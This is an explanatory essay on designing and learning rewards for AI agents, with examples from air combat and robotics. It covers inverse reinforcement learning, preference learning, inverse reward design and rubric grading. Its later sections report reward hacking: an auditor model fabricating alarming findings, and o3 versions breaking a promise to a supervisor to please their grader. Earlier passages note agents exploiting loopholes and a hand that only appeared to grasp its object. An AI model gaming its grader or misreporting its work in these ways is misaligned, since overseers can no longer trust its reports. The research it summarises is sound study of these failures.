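Suppose a model gives its top rating to every excellent plan and to 1% of bad plans. If a person proposes ten excellent plans and ten bad ones, a plan with the top rating is almost certainly excellent. But if an agent searches through 10,000 plans, of which ten are excellent and the rest are bad, about 100 bad plans also get the top rating. A top-rated plan chosen at random then has only a 9% chance of being excellent. The chance is lower still if the agent learns which features make the model overrate a plan.

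A reward that relies on a language model's judgments is no longer hand-written in the sense of the original argument. It is still true that nobody can write out a full list of values in advance, but this matters less because a learned judge can answer many questions as they come up. It remains uncertain whether its answers stay reliable when an agent is trying to score well on them, and whether training on them gives the agent the values they reflect.

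### Reward is not the optimization target

The argument so far assumes that a trained agent tries to maximise its reward. Alex Turner questioned this in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. During training, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. The agent doesn't have to represent the reward or aim at it. Similarly, a dog trained with biscuits may come to enjoy the tricks themselves.

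This could lead an agent to behave better than a faulty reward implies. Even if landing at once scores higher, as it did for the aircraft in the first section, an agent rewarded mainly for completed missions may learn to fly missions.

Turner's point applies to good rewards too, as in the case of the aircraft that learns to fly north instead of towards its target. If the learned goal can differ from the reward, writing a complete list of values into the reward would not guarantee that the agent has those values.

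The objection also applies less to programs that calculate the reward of each possible plan and choose the plan with the highest, because they do aim at the reward. Whatever an agent aims at, wide enough exploration during training can still lead it to a loophole, as happened with the racing boat in the lagoon.

The sacrifice premise should therefore say that a strong optimiser sacrifices what its *learned goal* omits, which may be more or less than its reward omits. An incomplete reward then doesn't necessarily lead to disaster, but designers also can't tell how an agent will behave in a new situation from its reward function alone.

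### Values without a common measure

Some philosophers doubt that the exchange rates exist, though the premise that nobody can list them suggests they are merely hard to find. These philosophers call two values *incommensurable* if no common unit measures both. Ruth Chang argues that two options may be *on a par*, meaning they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good.

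Suppose an agent controls a town's flood barriers and can save either the town's archive or a rare wetland. The officials in charge, who know all the facts, judge that neither choice is better. They would still think so if choosing the archive saved one more box of documents, so the options are not simply tied.

No single score can represent this. If the archive and the wetland have the same score, the archive with the extra box must score higher than the wetland. If their scores differ, one of them was already better. Bowling and colleagues' conditions rule out this failure of completeness, but Chang's account offers a reason to think it need not be a mistake.

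The choices people make in such cases need not reveal a rate. Someone choosing between two options that are on a par need not believe that one is better, and could reasonably choose the other next time. The philosopher John Broome explains these cases differently, arguing that it is often vague which option is better, much as it can be vague whether someone is bald. If Broome is right, there is still no precise rate for a designer to discover.

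A designer can use a range of rates instead. Saving the wetland might be worth 100 points, and saving the archive anywhere from 60 to 150. The extra box adds 1 point, making the range 61–151, which still contains 100. The agent acts by itself only if one option scores higher at every rate in the range, and otherwise it asks the officials. This keeps the decision with people, but they have to agree on the range and be available when the flood comes.

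Incommensurability makes the designer's task easier in one way, because any rate inside the range is defensible. A rate far outside the range would still be wrong, and so would a reward that leaves out the wetland. But an agent with one fixed rate would settle every such case the same way, while the officials might have decided differently from one flood to the next.

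## Learning the reward from people

People who can't write down their values can often still act on them or choose between two outcomes. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from such demonstrations, and *preference learning* infers one from such comparisons. *Inverse reward design* still uses a hand-written reward, but only as evidence of what the designer wanted.

### Demonstrations

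Suppose a pilot can reach a base by a 10-minute route over a town or a 12-minute route over the sea, and always chooses the sea. An observer might guess that the pilot's reward is −1 per minute and −c for crossing the town. The sea route then scores −12 and the town route −10 − c, so the pilot's choice is best for any c above 2.

A penalty of 5 and a penalty of 50 fit these flights equally well. But if a storm closes the sea route and the only other way round the town takes 20 minutes, an agent with a penalty of 5 crosses the town, because crossing scores −15 and going round scores −20. An agent with a penalty of 50 goes round. A reward of zero for everything also fits the pilot's flights, because all routes then tie for best.

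Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described all the reward functions that fit a given policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). As Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture on their paper, a reward function fits if the policy's action in every state leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. If all rewards are zero, every state is worth zero, so the reward function fits any policy. Ng and Russell therefore needed a further rule for choosing among reward functions. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they preferred simple ones that are zero in most states, and noted that other rules might be useful.

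An agent may not need the true reward if it only has to do as well as the expert. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that an agent can come close to the expert's performance, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, without finding that reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of flying time and town crossings, for example, an agent that matches the pilot's average on both earns the same return whatever the weights are. Matching the pilot's usual averages doesn't help when a storm makes them impossible to reach.

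Demonstrators also make mistakes. Many later methods assume that people choose better options more often, with probabilities proportional to e raised to each option's return. If the pilot takes the sea route on nine flights out of ten, then e^(c − 2) = 9, so c is about 4.2. The occasional lapse helps to measure the penalty. But if an outdated map leads the pilot over the town on most flights, the same calculation puts c below 2, which wrongly suggests that the pilot hardly minds flying over the town.

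Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem has no purely observational solution. They call whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour a *planner*. An observer sees only the behaviour, which for the pilot has at least three explanations:

- The pilot wants to spare the town and plans well.
- The pilot wants to disturb the town but plans so badly that every flight does the opposite.
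- The pilot wants nothing and flies over the sea out of habit.

Watching the pilot on a stormy day would narrow down c, but it couldn't show which of the three explanations is right, because all three can predict the same flights in every situation.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the last two, far-fetched as they may seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. This measure favours the habit explanation, which is wrong but about as short as an explanation can be, since it contains little besides the behaviour itself. It also doesn't clearly separate the hostile pilot from the sensible one. The hostile pilot's program is hardly longer, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged.

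The proof relies on a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined exactly, and it doesn't cover an observer who already knows something about how people plan. People constantly make assumptions about how others plan, and they often agree on who is being irrational. Engineers can build such assumptions into a method, but they can't get them from the demonstrations alone.

### Comparisons

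In preference learning, people only have to recognise good behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network called the *reward model* learned to predict the answers, and the agent trained on its output. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that the model gives to two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

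P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

Suppose clip A shows an aircraft breaking off an attack at 600 feet and clip B shows it pressing on to 200 feet. If the total rewards are R(A) = 2 and R(B) = 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. If an instructor prefers B, training raises R(B) and lowers R(A). The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, so 12 and 11 give the same result. A reward of zero everywhere predicts 50% for every pair, so it fits people's answers only if they choose at random.

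Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers a predicted probability of 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.71 and keeps every prediction at or below 0.95, which limits the effect of a single mistaken answer.

In a set of simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Agents had more trouble with Atari games, even with 5,500 comparisons, and in one game never got past the first level. It isn't clear how anyone would write a reward for a backflip by hand, but a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

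People sometimes gave better guidance than the official score. In a racing game, an agent learning from the score was unlikely to discover by chance how to overtake, but people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. Their feedback worked like a shaping term, but it was not guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

A reward model is still a proxy, and it is least reliable for behaviour absent from its training data. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this, but it doesn't help when people misjudge what they see, as with the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp its object.

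If raters share a bias, more answers make the model more confident in the wrong reward. *B-Pref* (2021) uses the same formula and warns that ignoring raters' systematic biases can lead to poor results.

### A written reward as evidence

A hand-written reward is most reliable in the situations its designer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses this to make a robot cautious in other situations. In its example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass, and the robot later comes to lava, which the designer had not considered.

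Suppose the written reward is −3 for a step on grass and −1 for any other step. On the training map, crossing the grass takes two steps on dirt and two on grass, for a total of −8. Going around takes six steps on dirt, for a total of −6, so the robot goes around.

The method infers the true reward by assuming that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour *on the training map*. In the simplest version, the probability of a written reward is proportional to e raised to the return, under the true reward, of the behaviour it produces. For example, the designer could have written a reward that sends the robot round or one that sends it across.

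- If grass truly costs 3 per step, the designer writes the reward for going round with probability e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 0.88.
- If grass truly costs only 1, crossing is worth −4, and the probability is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) = 0.12.

A robot that considered both costs equally likely beforehand is now 88% sure that grass costs 3.

The training map has no lava, so the robot would behave the same way there whatever the value of lava. The written reward, read literally, gives −1 per step on lava, but the robot learns nothing about lava from it. Suppose the robot considers three values for lava equally likely. On a new map, it can walk straight ahead, taking two steps on dirt and two on lava, or take a detour of eight steps on dirt.

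| True value of a lava step | Straight ahead | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −42 | −8 |
| −1 (as written) | −4 | −8 |
| +18 | +34 | −8 |

A robot that follows the written reward walks into the lava, and so does one that maximises the average over the three values, because the direct route averages −4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot judge each route by its worst case, so it takes the detour. They acknowledge that this robot would also avoid the unknown terrain if it were a pot of gold.

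In simulated tests, the method greatly reduced the number of runs that entered lava, even when the robot had no lava detector and only 50 raw measurements for each square. All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the three known types, partly because the classifier could label lava as the target.

The method also requires knowing which situations the designer considered, and its list of possible rewards must include one close to the true reward. It assumes that designers make simple, random errors, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had not yet tested it with people.

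*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) takes up an earlier suggestion that the robot could ask the designer when it is unsure. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the software combines them as evidence about one true reward. A designer of combat agents could write one score for fights over the sea and another for fights over a desert. If an agent then came to a town, it would at least not treat the lack of a penalty for harming the town as proof that harm is acceptable.

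### Principles and rubrics

Developers of language models adopted preference learning because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. They also express their standards in words. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers according to written principles, and its choices train the reward model.

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for scoring answers to a particular task. For a medical question, it might give 3 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and subtract 2 for an invented drug dose. Another language model grades the answer, and the total is the reward. Anyone can read the rubric, but someone must again set the trade-offs by hand. Here, an answer that recommends an ambulance and invents a dose scores +1, so it beats a harmless answer that scores 0.

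How the judge scores also affects how easily the reward can be gamed. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When a judge scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations were harder to game. The auditor trained on them matched a larger model overall, but its training also had to include harmless targets to prevent false alarms.

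OpenAI rewarded general traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in realistic scenarios and reported improvements on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model but found much weaker effects on others. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

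### Models that follow the grader

Even a good reward model doesn't determine what a trained model aims at. Turner argued that an agent need not aim at its reward, though some agents do. A model that follows its *grader*, the automated process that scores its output, behaves exactly like one that follows its developers' intentions wherever the grader and those intentions agree.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants. In the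 test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish a programming task. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task finished | Grader wants honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the main change came from teaching it that the grader rewards honesty. A developer might welcome the 9%, but that figure seems to depend on what the model expects the grader to reward.

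Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or EU law, while conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The rise was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. When they tried the method on models trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party, but the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They attribute this to its weak training.

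The effect doesn't seem to be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 and Olmo 3 training runs differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning alone is not enough to produce the effect.

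Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common. The framework is meant to help developers find and address the pressures that favour misaligned traits.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a developer can do 10,000 practice runs. A trick that works on only one task is practiced in all 10,000 if every run uses that task, but in only 100 if the runs are spread evenly over 100 tasks. The habit of working out what the grader rewards can still improve in all 10,000.

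The toy model assumes that this habit gives an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. It also treats each run as either reward-seeking or not. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well without being reward-seeking, so varied training should strengthen useful general skills too. Developers can't avoid varied training, because they need it to stop an aircraft from learning "fly north" when they meant "fly to the target".

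### Demonstrations and preferences in combat

Military researchers have used demonstrations mostly to help agents learn, and have kept a hand-written score. In the TigerClaw ground battle, *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* used one recorded human game to choose starting positions of increasing difficulty. The trained agent matched the human expert's performance, as measured by the designers' hand-written reward. Lebanoff and colleagues compared ways of copying a demonstrator's behaviour and also ranked the results by a hand-written score.

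Pilots could instead compare recorded fights, but comparing them takes longer than judging a backflip. An instructor can rarely tell from two seconds of video whether a turn at long range was wise. If an instructor watches two ten-minute fights at ten times normal speed, each comparison takes two minutes, and 900 comparisons take 30 hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of short clips cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, but a fighter pilot's time costs much more.

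The learned reward also depends on which pilots answer. Suppose 60% of them prefer to break off an attack at 500 feet and 40% prefer to press on. The reward model fits this split with a difference of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 points in favour of breaking off. An agent that maximises the reward then breaks off every time, so the minority's view has no effect on its behaviour. If there are 100 pilots and the 40 who would press on answer twice as many questions each, they outvote the others by 80 answers to 60, and the agent always presses on.

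DARPA's In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, deals with decisions on which trusted experts disagree. Its main example is deciding whom to treat first in medical triage. Researchers describe each expert by measurable attributes instead of averaging the experts' judgments. They then build algorithms to match a chosen profile and score how close the match is. They also study whether people are more willing to delegate decisions to an algorithm that resembles them.

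Matching an algorithm to one person avoids losing minority views and gives the algorithm a more consistent standard. But someone still has to choose the person, and a close match shows only that the algorithm decides as that person would. If a medic consistently underestimates internal injuries, an algorithm matched to that medic will too. People may also trust an algorithm because it shares their mistakes. For the use of force, the law limits which profiles a commander may choose, however much the commander trusts them.

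### Reading a learned reward

A hand-written reward is easier to inspect than a learned one. A reader can see from PHANG-MAN's formulas that the reward for its own guns disappears inside 1,000 feet, and can work out with simple arithmetic that the TigerClaw reward favours an attack in which nearly two thirds of the units die. Nobody can find such faults by reading the weights of a neural network. A tester can give a learned reward model invented outcomes and check its scores, but will find only the faults they think to look for.

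A readable reward can still be wrong. Experts in the Hungry Thirsty study made mistakes with rewards of only four numbers. For some qualities, people's judgement is probably the better source. Pilots can easily see that a simulated wingman turns too much, but they would struggle to write a formula for natural flying. A reward model trained on their judgements could score that part, while losses, friendly fire and limits on the use of force stay in written terms that a commander can check.

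Some reward models are also readable. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Bewley, Lawry and Richards used comparisons of simulated fast-jet flights to learn a tree of rules that scores each flight and gives the reasons for the score. The tree was competitive with neural reward models in their tests. However, a computer program supplied the preferences, so the tests don't show how well the method works when pilots disagree.
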